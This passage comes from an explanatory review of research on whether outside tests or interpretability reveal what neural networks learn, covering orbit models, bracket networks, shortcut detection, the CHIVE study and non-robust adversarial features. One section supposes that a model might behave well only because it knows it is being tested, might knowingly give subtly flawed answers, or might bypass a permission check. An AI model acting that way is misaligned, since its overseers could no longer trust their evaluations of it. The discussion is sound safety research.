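The 7,000 values for each coordinate were separate tokens. At the start of training, the network had no information that value 3,500 lies next to value 3,501. It had to learn this from the orbits, and it did so only partly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the numbers that represent the tokens in the network, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, and a network that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate distances accurately.

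They made three changes:

1. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens.
2. They added random noise to past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.
3. They varied how many past positions the network could see.

The third change decided which kind of model the network became. In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough to calculate the next one if the force is known:

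r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations, and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the sun. A network given only two positions needs something like the last term, but one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve, as Kepler would have done.

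Liu and colleagues tested this by trying to recover the force and the dimensions of the ellipse from the networks' activations.

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The Kepler-like network predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have kept the one that did not base its predictions on forces.

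This is good evidence that the original failure came from one way of training rather than a general limit of transformers. It doesn't show that the new network would pass the original test, because Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe. Their task was also easier. It had one planet, one time interval and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the 2025 experiment, the heaviest suns were ten times as massive as the lightest, and the network would have had to infer the mass from the motion.

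### What the further training changes

Further training changes the model being tested. If a network predicts forces badly afterwards, it may never have had the information needed to predict them, or the training may have destroyed it.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, found evidence of the second. They repeated the orbit experiment and also estimated the force from a weighted sum of the original network's activations, without changing the network. On 50 new test sets, this estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a weighted sum of the raw inputs. When they trained all the network's weights to predict forces, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true force. Training just the last layer gave a correlation of 0.65.

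They also found that the further training had weakened the network's information about speed and distance, but not about mass. They blame the small dataset, in which the sun always had the same mass. This is a fair criticism of the test on our own solar system, but it does not explain the false laws of gravity, because the 9,000 systems in that experiment had suns of different masses.

Further training can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks trained to simulate a supernova, though none did this well. Estimating the explosion's energy from the unchanged activations gave an average error of 140%, but further training of all the weights reduced this to 18%. The network had presumably learned from the new examples how to estimate the energy. A tester can check for this by giving an untrained network the same examples, as Vafa and colleagues did for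 the line and Othello.

The two groups' results on orbits are compatible, because the original network could contain information about forces that ordinary further training failed to use. That failure matters to a scientist who plans to adapt such a network to a new task, but a poor result after further training does not prove that the network had learned nothing about forces from the orbits.

### Choosing a structure to test

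A tester also has to specify the states in advance. A low score then means only that the model does not use those states, and the tester has to guess what it uses instead. Vafa and colleagues guessed that the model used legal moves and found support for this, but they acknowledge that having to specify the states is a limitation and hope for methods that work out a model's states automatically. People know the right states for physics and board games, but nobody can list them for chest X-rays. A hospital could still check whether a model groups X-rays by diagnosis or by marker.

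The probe is also hard to apply to the largest models because the tester must train the model repeatedly, which is expensive and often impossible if a company doesn't release the weights. Vafa and colleagues ran only a small substitute test on the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put 450 positions of a planet in the prompt, with the strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the force at the others. For most of the five solar systems, the answers were poor, and the formulas fitted to them did not match Newton's law.

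*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, a September 2026 study, reports a similar gap in general-purpose models for tables of numbers. The models fill in missing values in physical data well but show no sign of using the units of measurement, which restrict the form any physical law can take.

The prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so a model had to recognise that the numbers were forces before it could apply the law of gravity, which was certainly in its training data. Failure to apply the law is therefore weak evidence about what the three language models know of gravity. It is even weaker evidence about the models that have replaced them, since the three date from 2025.

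## Whether looking inside the model does better

When the orbit network failed to predict forces, researchers had to look inside it to find that the way it received coordinates was part of the reason. Interpretability, the study of networks' internals, aims to do more than explain failures afterwards. Someone who understands how a model works should be able to say what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried, which is where outside tests have the most trouble. So a fair way to judge internal evidence is to ask whether it improves such predictions. (Even a correct account of a model would not be an account of lungs or planets, but it could still show which X-rays the model will get wrong.)

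### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Wattenberg and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. In the training data, every acceptable string was properly nested, like (()()), and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A transformer could therefore classify all these strings correctly either by counting the brackets or by checking that they nest. All 270 scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the same kind.

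The two rules give different answers for strings such as )(, which has as many opening brackets as closing ones but closes one before opening it. Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 such strings. A network that counts brackets would accept them all, and one that checks nesting would reject them all. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 12 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. Those 12 cannot have used that rule on the familiar strings, because they would have accepted half of the bad ones. The remaining networks fell in between.

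To predict these results from the inside, the researchers looked at the networks' attention heads. At each position in a string, a head gives a weight to every earlier position, and the weights determine how much information it takes from each. Li and colleagues recorded the weights at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer, and compared them with the depth of each position j:

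d(j) = (opening brackets up to j) − (closing brackets up to j)

In `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. A string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets is properly nested exactly when its depth never falls below zero. A head counted as tracking depth if it gave more weight to every position below zero than to any other position, or the reverse. It had to do this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

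The researchers searched for depth-tracking heads using only familiar strings, then tested the networks on new strings. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. The number of layers explains part of this, because one-layer networks never had these heads and never learned the rule. But the link also held among networks trained with the same settings. Wherever those networks varied widely, at least three-quarters of the ones with a depth-tracking head did at least as well on the new strings as the median network without one.

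To test whether the attention patterns caused the nesting behaviour, Li and colleagues then made every head give equal weight to all earlier positions. Networks whose heads had picked out the positions below zero in the new strings now rejected fewer of those strings, as one would expect if the pattern helped to carry out the rule. Networks whose heads had picked out the positions on the same side of zero as the end of the string rejected more of them. This second pattern was a sign of the nesting rule but interfered with it, perhaps because it was a by-product of learning to nest.

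This contrast depends on sorting the heads by what they did on the new strings. A forecaster would have to sort them by what they did on familiar strings, and with that sorting the change tended to reduce nesting for both types. The change also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5 percentage points on average, so someone who had tried it only on those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

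Giving a network the string )( goes a long way towards settling whether it counts brackets or checks their nesting, so nobody needs to look inside it to find out. Looking inside would be more useful where nobody can produce the deciding input, but Li and colleagues needed such inputs, and hundreds of networks, to confirm that the heads were a reliable sign. A hospital has one network, and if it had the X-rays that separate posture from disease, it could simply test the network on them.

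### Predicting which answers will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use internal evidence to predict whether a language model will answer a particular prompt correctly. If the prompt asks for the capital of the country where Kyoto is, a model that works out the answer in steps has to identify the country first, so its activations should contain a representation of Japan that affects the answer. One of their methods checks whether the model forms such a representation when given the prompt. The other uses the value of that representation to predict whether the answer will be right.

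Both methods were tested on tasks that involved manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They predicted correctness well on familiar kinds of prompt. On unfamiliar kinds, they beat methods that use features of the model regardless of whether those features affect its output.

This seems to conflict with the bracket experiment, in which a pattern that hindered the nesting rule still predicted it, but the two studies tested different predictions. Li and colleagues compared many networks, and anything that tends to develop alongside a rule can help to identify the networks that have learned it. Huang and colleagues compared one model's answers to different prompts. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers may stop doing so when the prompts change, whereas a feature that produces the answer is more likely to remain informative. However, Huang and colleagues'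 methods require a researcher to know which intermediate steps matter, which is easy for a question about Kyoto but much harder for an X-ray.

### Finding a shortcut without any mistakes to study

Many methods look for shortcuts in a model's mistakes. They fail if the data contain no counterexamples, for instance if every X-ray with a certain marker comes from a sick patient. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, look in the model's weights instead. Their method, BEE, relies on models such as CLIP, which turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture of a dog and the word "dog" get similar embeddings, so it is possible to compare a classifier's weights directly with words. The method works as follows:

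1. Build a simple classifier on top of CLIP, with one list of weights for each class. Set each list to the embedding of the class's name, such as "fire truck".
2. Train the classifier on labelled images. The weights move towards whatever helps to predict the class.
3. Collect phrases from automatic captions of the training images, and remove the ones that describe a class.
4. Score each remaining phrase c for each class k.
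5. Keep the phrases with the highest scores, with a cut-off where the curve of ranked scores bends most.

The score is

s = w_k · M(c) − min over k′ of ( w_k′ · M(c) )

Here w_k is the list of weights for class k, M(c) is the embedding of the phrase, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The score is high if the phrase matches this class much better than it matches its worst-matching class.

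For ImageNet's "fire truck" class, one of the phrases was "firemen". To test it, Păduraru and colleagues had an image generator produce 1,000 pictures of peafowl, and the classifier recognised all of them. They then generated 1,000 pictures of firemen with a peafowl. The classifier recognised the bird in 5.3% of these and answered "fire truck" for 93.4%, although the pictures were not meant to show a fire truck. Adding people of any kind could explain part of the drop, but not why almost every wrong answer was "fire truck". In another test, adding a man reading a newspaper lowered recognition of a Mexican hairless dog from 47.5% to 0.9%, and the classifier chose "crossword" for 36.6% of the pictures.

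This is strong evidence that internals can be useful. ImageNet has about 50 validation photographs per class, and probably none of them shows a firefighter beside a peafowl. Examining the weights led to a prediction that few people would have thought to test, and an outside test then confirmed it.

BEE can find only shortcuts that appear in the captions. A captioning program might mention a firefighter, but probably not the height of a patient's shoulders. The method also needs a model that places words and inputs in the same space. However, Păduraru and colleagues report that the shortcuts persist when they train the whole network instead of just the added layer, and that these shortcuts also affect other models.

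### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Earlier explanation methods were supposed to work on almost any network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three types in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the output, like the maps in the COVID-19 study. Concept activation measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "stripes". Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an output.

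The researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. For example, they put a hospital's tag on every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. The other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, they measured

spurious score = P( f(x′) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

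where x is an image without the planted feature, x′ is the same image with the feature added, and j is the class that the feature accompanied in training. Networks above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and networks below 0.1 for all the planted features counted as normal. This score is a counterfactual edit, so the researchers used an outside test to establish the truth and then judged the explanations against it.

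When the researchers knew what to look for, heatmaps and concept activation could reveal the tag and the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. Heatmaps could also highlight a planted feature in a network that did not use it. To imitate a user who suspects nothing, the researchers took images without the planted feature and compared explanations from normal networks with explanations from networks with a shortcut. None of the methods reliably distinguished the two kinds of network.

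Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. None of the three types of explanation helped people detect a shortcut when they had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Among people who had been warned, only concept activation helped, and only with visible shortcuts. A user of concept activation has to name the concept, just as someone who edits an input has to name the feature to change. So these methods were of little use when a hospital would most need them, which is when it does not suspect that the model relies on posture or a marker.

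### Sorting heatmaps and correcting networks

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a 2019 method, is meant to reveal unsuspected shortcuts. It produces a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps. If a network uses a watermark for some images and the shape of a mouth for others, the two kinds of heatmap should form separate groups, which a person can then inspect.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy under difficult but realistic conditions. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images, and as few as 10 images in a class contradicted the shortcut. In one dataset, the network was supposed to judge the brightness of a small square but could use the background instead. It scored 97.5% on held-out images with the same link between background and brightness, and 51.1% on a balanced test.

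SpRAy worked almost perfectly on the squares. It did much worse on portraits in which the boldness of a watermark indicated whether the person was smiling. Of the 30 images it identified as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, only 6 had one. When the shortcut was the person's gender and the task was to recognise blond hair, Delzer and Bender got no usable groups. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the groups by eye. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done the same.

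Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been real discoveries. It grouped some tissue slides by a black bar across the image, and the portraits by background colour. Both features could have correlated with the labels by chance in these small datasets, but nobody tested whether the networks relied on them.

Delzer and Bender also compared five ways to correct a network that has learned a shortcut. Four of them require labels showing which images contain the shortcut feature. The table gives average accuracy on new images for the five datasets where SpRAy could supply those labels. In this average, images that contradict the shortcut count as much as the others.

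| Correction | How it works | With correct labels | With SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of each kind of image | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | Retrains the network with more weight on the kinds it gets wrong | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the part of the activations that represents the shortcut | 77.6% | 74.3% |
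| RR-ClArC | Retrains the network to respond less to that part of the activations | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | Adds edited images to the training data | 85.0% | 85.0% (uses no labels) |

The two ClArC methods interpret activations, and on average they did better than DFR and Group DRO, which do not. Internal evidence was therefore useful for correcting a shortcut once someone had identified it. But the most successful method, CFKD, is closer to an outside test and doesn't require anyone to interpret activations. It makes small, realistic changes to an image until the network's answer flips, and a teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the changed image goes into the training data with the original label.

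The comparison somewhat favoured CFKD, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data that the other methods did not have. It also put DFR at a disadvantage, because DFR normally retrains on fresh images. For most datasets, the validation data contained only two images of each rare kind, so the choice of settings depended a good deal on luck.

### Simplified accounts of a network

An explanation of a large network has to leave things out. Researchers often keep only the main directions in which the activations vary, or treat similar activations as identical. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues checked whether models simplified in these ways still behave like the originals. They used transformers trained on bracket strings and on completing computer code.

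The simplified versions matched the original networks more closely on familiar inputs than on new kinds of input. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new kinds of input where the original generalised, so someone relying on it would have been too pessimistic about the network. In other cases it did better than the original, which would have made them too optimistic. Checking the simplified version on familiar data would not have revealed either mistake.

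### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

These studies used small networks, planted shortcuts or classifiers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, test whether internal evidence helps to explain what language models do with ordinary requests. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt. To get enough examples, they built an automated pipeline called CHIVE:

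1. Run a language model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour in the responses and write a yes-or-no question that defines it.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, run the first model 30 times on each version, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
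4. Have a judge, also a language model, score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one prompt, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, was asked to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

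Further edits helped rule out other explanations. The error rate was 93% when the function appeared without the surrounding program, so the rest of the code was not causing the errors. It was 57% with the names "upper" and "lower", and 73% when a comment explained what the two numbers really did. Gemma evidently relied on the names more than on the arithmetic, and the agent established this without looking at any activations.

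Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They left out claims in between, so that chance variation in a sample of 30 responses would rarely cause a claim to be mislabelled. Renaming the two numbers changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit was true. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had thought those edits worth trying.

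A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features, each with a short description. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

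| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. With different numbers of calls and amounts of output per call, the change in Opus's AUC relative to reading the conversation alone ranged from −0.012 to +0.004. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers put back the claims they had filtered out as vague, hard to reproduce or confounded.

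The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus was more likely to say that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% for edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% for edits that did. In one case, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, which made it seem that Gemma had picked a celebrity, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

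The tools usually described both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but a reader could already see both in the conversation. The predictor needed evidence of whether the feature caused the behaviour. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 3.

The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier tests on models trained to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word they must not reveal. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted quirk shows up in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually part of the prompt, so nothing in the activations stands out. Success with planted quirks is therefore weak evidence that a tool will explain behaviour that arises naturally.

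The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers. The trained models did about as well as Opus, which used only the conversation. If a model had special access to its own workings, it should predict its own answers better than another model with the same training could. In a test with two small models, neither had this advantage.

### Behaviour that is hard to test from outside

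CHIVE was a demanding comparison for the internal tools. Each claim concerns an edit to the prompt, so anyone who can query the model can check the claim by running the experiment. The researchers did not let the predictors alter activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could do, so it is unclear how much the tools could have helped.

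*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the paper, discusses what the result means for the researchers' own work. Several of them work at Anthropic, which often uses such tools in its published safety evaluations. One of the researchers argues in the post that the tools are most promising where no realistic outside test is possible, and gives two examples.

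A model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it has recognised that it is being tested. The natural black-box test is to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill a person. A model might also knowingly give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. Testers can edit the prompts, but they cannot score the answers. In both cases, the activations might contain evidence that the outputs do not.

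The author still expected the tools to help with some of the CHIVE cases. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story, it picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. It chose the show mostly because it came first in the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool might have shown that list position was unusually prominent in the activations. The author thinks this may sometimes have happened, but misleading output from the tools cancelled out any benefit.

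The argument for using the tools on harder cases is reasonable, but CHIVE gives no evidence that they work there. The post concedes that failure on simple, checkable behaviour is not encouraging. It also notes that statements about what a model "believed" often imply a prediction about its behaviour. If a tool suggests that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it thought otherwise. The tools failed to help with predictions of this kind. The post recommends treating such statements as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

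Internal tools could also suggest causes that nobody has thought of, as BEE did with the firemen. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly, for instance why it answered an English prompt in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data ended before those cases appeared, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

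## Useful patterns that people cannot recognise

Once found, every shortcut in the previous sections was something people could name, such as a marker, a fireman or the first place in a list. Neural networks also learn patterns that people cannot name or even see. Some of these predict the right answer on new data, so it is hard to say whether they are spurious.

Researchers found such patterns by studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong but a person would still get them right. In a well-known case, a network labelled a picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to notice. To find such a change, a program calculates how each pixel affects the network's loss, changes every pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this many times. No pixel may change by more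 than a limit ε, often 4/255, which is four steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. The program needs the network's weights for this calculation, but nobody has to interpret them, so this still counts as testing the model from outside.

Many researchers at first blamed adversarial examples on faults in the network, for instance that it had fitted accidents of its training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that they can also come from patterns that really do predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. They define these patterns for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1 and a feature f gives a number for each image x. A feature is useful if

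E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ within the limit:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose a faint texture averages +0.2 on X-rays of sick patients and −0.2 on X-rays of healthy ones, so the first average is 0.2. If an invisible change to the image can move the texture's value by 0.5 either way, the second average is −0.3, and the texture indicates the wrong diagnosis on average. A shadow on the lung might average +0.9 and −0.9, and the same change might move its value by only 0.1. Its second average would then be 0.8, so it would be robust.

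### Learning from labels that look wrong

To find out whether non-robust features help with new images, Ilyas and colleagues tried to train a network on nothing else:

1. Train a network on ordinary images from CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick one of the ten classes at random.
3. Alter the image imperceptibly until the network assigns it to that class.
4. Label the altered image with that class, and train a new network on these images alone.
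5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

The new training set looks like nonsense to a person because only about one label in ten happens to be right. Yet the second network, trained on this set, classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly. It should have learned nothing about real trucks if the alterations had merely exploited faults in the first network.

Another version replaced the random choice with a fixed rule that might, for instance, label every cat "deer". The visible animal then perfectly predicts the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible animals would call every new cat a deer and get almost nothing right.

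| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because these networks could have fitted their training data using patterns that people can see. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) report that the networks followed the invisible patterns more than the visible ones.

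Non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed wrong labels. The better a design learned from these images, the more often the original adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of that design.

Another of their results has held up less well. They built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and found that networks trained on it in the ordinary way were harder to fool. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). A network trained on the mislabelled images again learned to classify ordinary ones. But when test images were altered by up to 8/255, a network trained on the "robust" images classified only 2.0% of them correctly, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training,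 in which a network trains on altered images with their correct labels. The "robust" images evidently still contained non-robust features.

### Whether the first network leaked its answers

The labels in these experiments came from a trained network, and Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that they could have passed on what that network had learned. He showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had labelled wrongly, keeping the wrong labels. The new network classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

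Wallace also used a network that reads handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing with these labels, then read 91.04% of real digits correctly. In a smaller demonstration, he gave random labels to 32 points on a plane, trained a network to fit them all, and made adversarial examples from them. A new network, trained on the examples that had fooled the first network, gave the original label for 23 of the 32 points. Guessing would do this well about 1 time in 100. Since the original labels were random, the new network had picked up something that the first had memorised.

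Engstrom and colleagues replied that their experiments also worked when the two networks had different designs, so the second could not have copied the first one's weights. It must have learned to use the same features, as they had originally claimed. They interpreted Wallace's result in the same way. A half-trained network may label green pictures as frogs, and a network trained on its mistakes will learn to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

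Wallace's objection would be stronger if any large set of a network's answers were enough to reproduce the network. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides evidence against this. Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. The labels matched the first network's answers as closely as in the original experiment, so the difference in results must come from how the images were altered.

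The reply seems right on the main point. Memorised labels could pass from one network to another in the 32-point example, but Wallace tested the second network on those same points. Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on new images, where memorised labels would not have helped.

A different kind of leak did affect the version with random labels. Pushing a picture of a frog towards "truck" may make it very slightly more like a truck in ways that people would recognise if the change were larger. Goh (2019) estimates in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such faint robust features account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. They cannot explain the results with fixed wrong labels, because there the visible animal points to the wrong answer much more strongly than the faint features point to the right one. The figures of 43.7% and 64.4% from that version are therefore better evidence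 for non-robust features than the higher figures from random labels.

### Patterns in the data and faults in one network

Nakkiran's examples show that some adversarial examples are just faults in one network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim otherwise. Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and compared the copies' average output before and after an alteration:

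score = distance( F(x), F(x′) ) / typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes

Here F is the average output of the four copies, x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. Suppose an alteration makes the first network classify an image of a frog as a truck. If the copies' output changes as much as it would between ordinary images of a frog and a truck, the score is about 1, and the alteration has changed a feature that all the networks use. If their output hardly changes, the score is near 0, and the alteration has exploited a fault in the first network.

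When only tiny alterations were possible, a large share of the successful ones exploited faults, but above a certain size, most changed shared features. The two kinds also responded differently to edits such as cropping and rotating: ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those made to fool only one network went back to the right label. A hospital could use retrained copies in the same way without understanding how any of them work, but a shortcut that all the copies share would also get a high score.

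*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In other experiments, people looked at nonsense images that networks had confidently labelled, and guessed the networks' labels more often than they would have by chance. So there may be no sharp line between the patterns people can recognise and those they can't.

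### Where these patterns stop helping

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the useful patterns came from networks trained on labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these patterns also help networks that learn without labels in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Such a network may learn by filling in hidden parts of images, removing noise, or recognising two versions of the same image. The researchers trained networks in these ways on images made to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then added a simple classifier on top. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

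On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1% of the ordinary accuracy under every training method, while non-robust features kept only 30.7% under the worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, non-robust features kept 64.5% of the accuracy when the network was trained with labels, but only 7.4% when it learned to match two versions of an image. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" rather than really useful.

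That conclusion depends on what the features are meant to be used for. Learning a faint texture barely helps a network fill in missing patches, because the texture hardly affects whether a patch looks right. But the same texture can predict the label of a new image, as it did in the original experiment. The study still shows that how much a network learns from these patterns depends heavily on how it is trained.

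In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment in a more practical setting, using five collections of medical images. Networks trained on non-robust features alone reached an average per-class accuracy of 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from faint robust features, since Goh found that such features leaked into the random-label design.

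The researchers also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which discourages a network from relying on non-robust features. They tested both kinds of network on ordinary images and on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and changes in contrast.

| Training | Tissue slides | Degraded tissue slides | Retina scans | Degraded retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | 82.90% | 27.72% |
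| Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Using every available pattern therefore raised scores by ten to twelve points on familiar images of these two kinds but lowered them by much more on degraded ones. For the chest X-rays, however, adversarial training did not give the best results on degraded images, and even the networks trained only on non-robust features performed well on them.

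Mouton and colleagues used artificially damaged images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the networks might behave differently on full-size images from another hospital. Training on degraded images might also have narrowed the gap. Still, the results for most of the collections are consistent with the worry that patterns people cannot recognise are more likely to fail when conditions change.

### A third possibility besides signal and noise

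A pattern that predicts labels on new images is not random noise, but this does not prove that it belongs to the things in the images. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that it may be an artefact, a systematic, reproducible pattern created by the interaction of an instrument with the world. For example, lens flare appears in a photograph whenever a bright light strikes the lens at a certain angle, even though there is no bright ring in the scene.

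The Doppler effect is another pattern that can mislead or inform people, depending on whether they know its cause. The pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes. A listener who had never heard of the effect might conclude that the horn itself had changed, while one who understands it can use the change in pitch to calculate the train's speed. Weather radar measures the speed of approaching rain in much the same way.

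The Gibbs phenomenon shows this in mathematics. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Take a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0 and then stays at 1 for a while. The sum of the first n waves is

S(x) = (4/π) · [ sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + … + (sin (2n−1)x)/(2n−1) ]

With five waves, the sum climbs to 1.18 just after the jump before settling near 1. With 125 waves, it still climbs to 1.18, but 25 times closer to the jump. Adding more waves never removes the overshoot. It reliably shows where the signal jumps, but gives the wrong height. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot could help a doctor time the beats, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

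Image-generating networks produce artefacts too. Early networks left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these patterns to the way the networks enlarge images, and could then predict and reduce them. Buckner wants a similar theory for the patterns behind adversarial examples.

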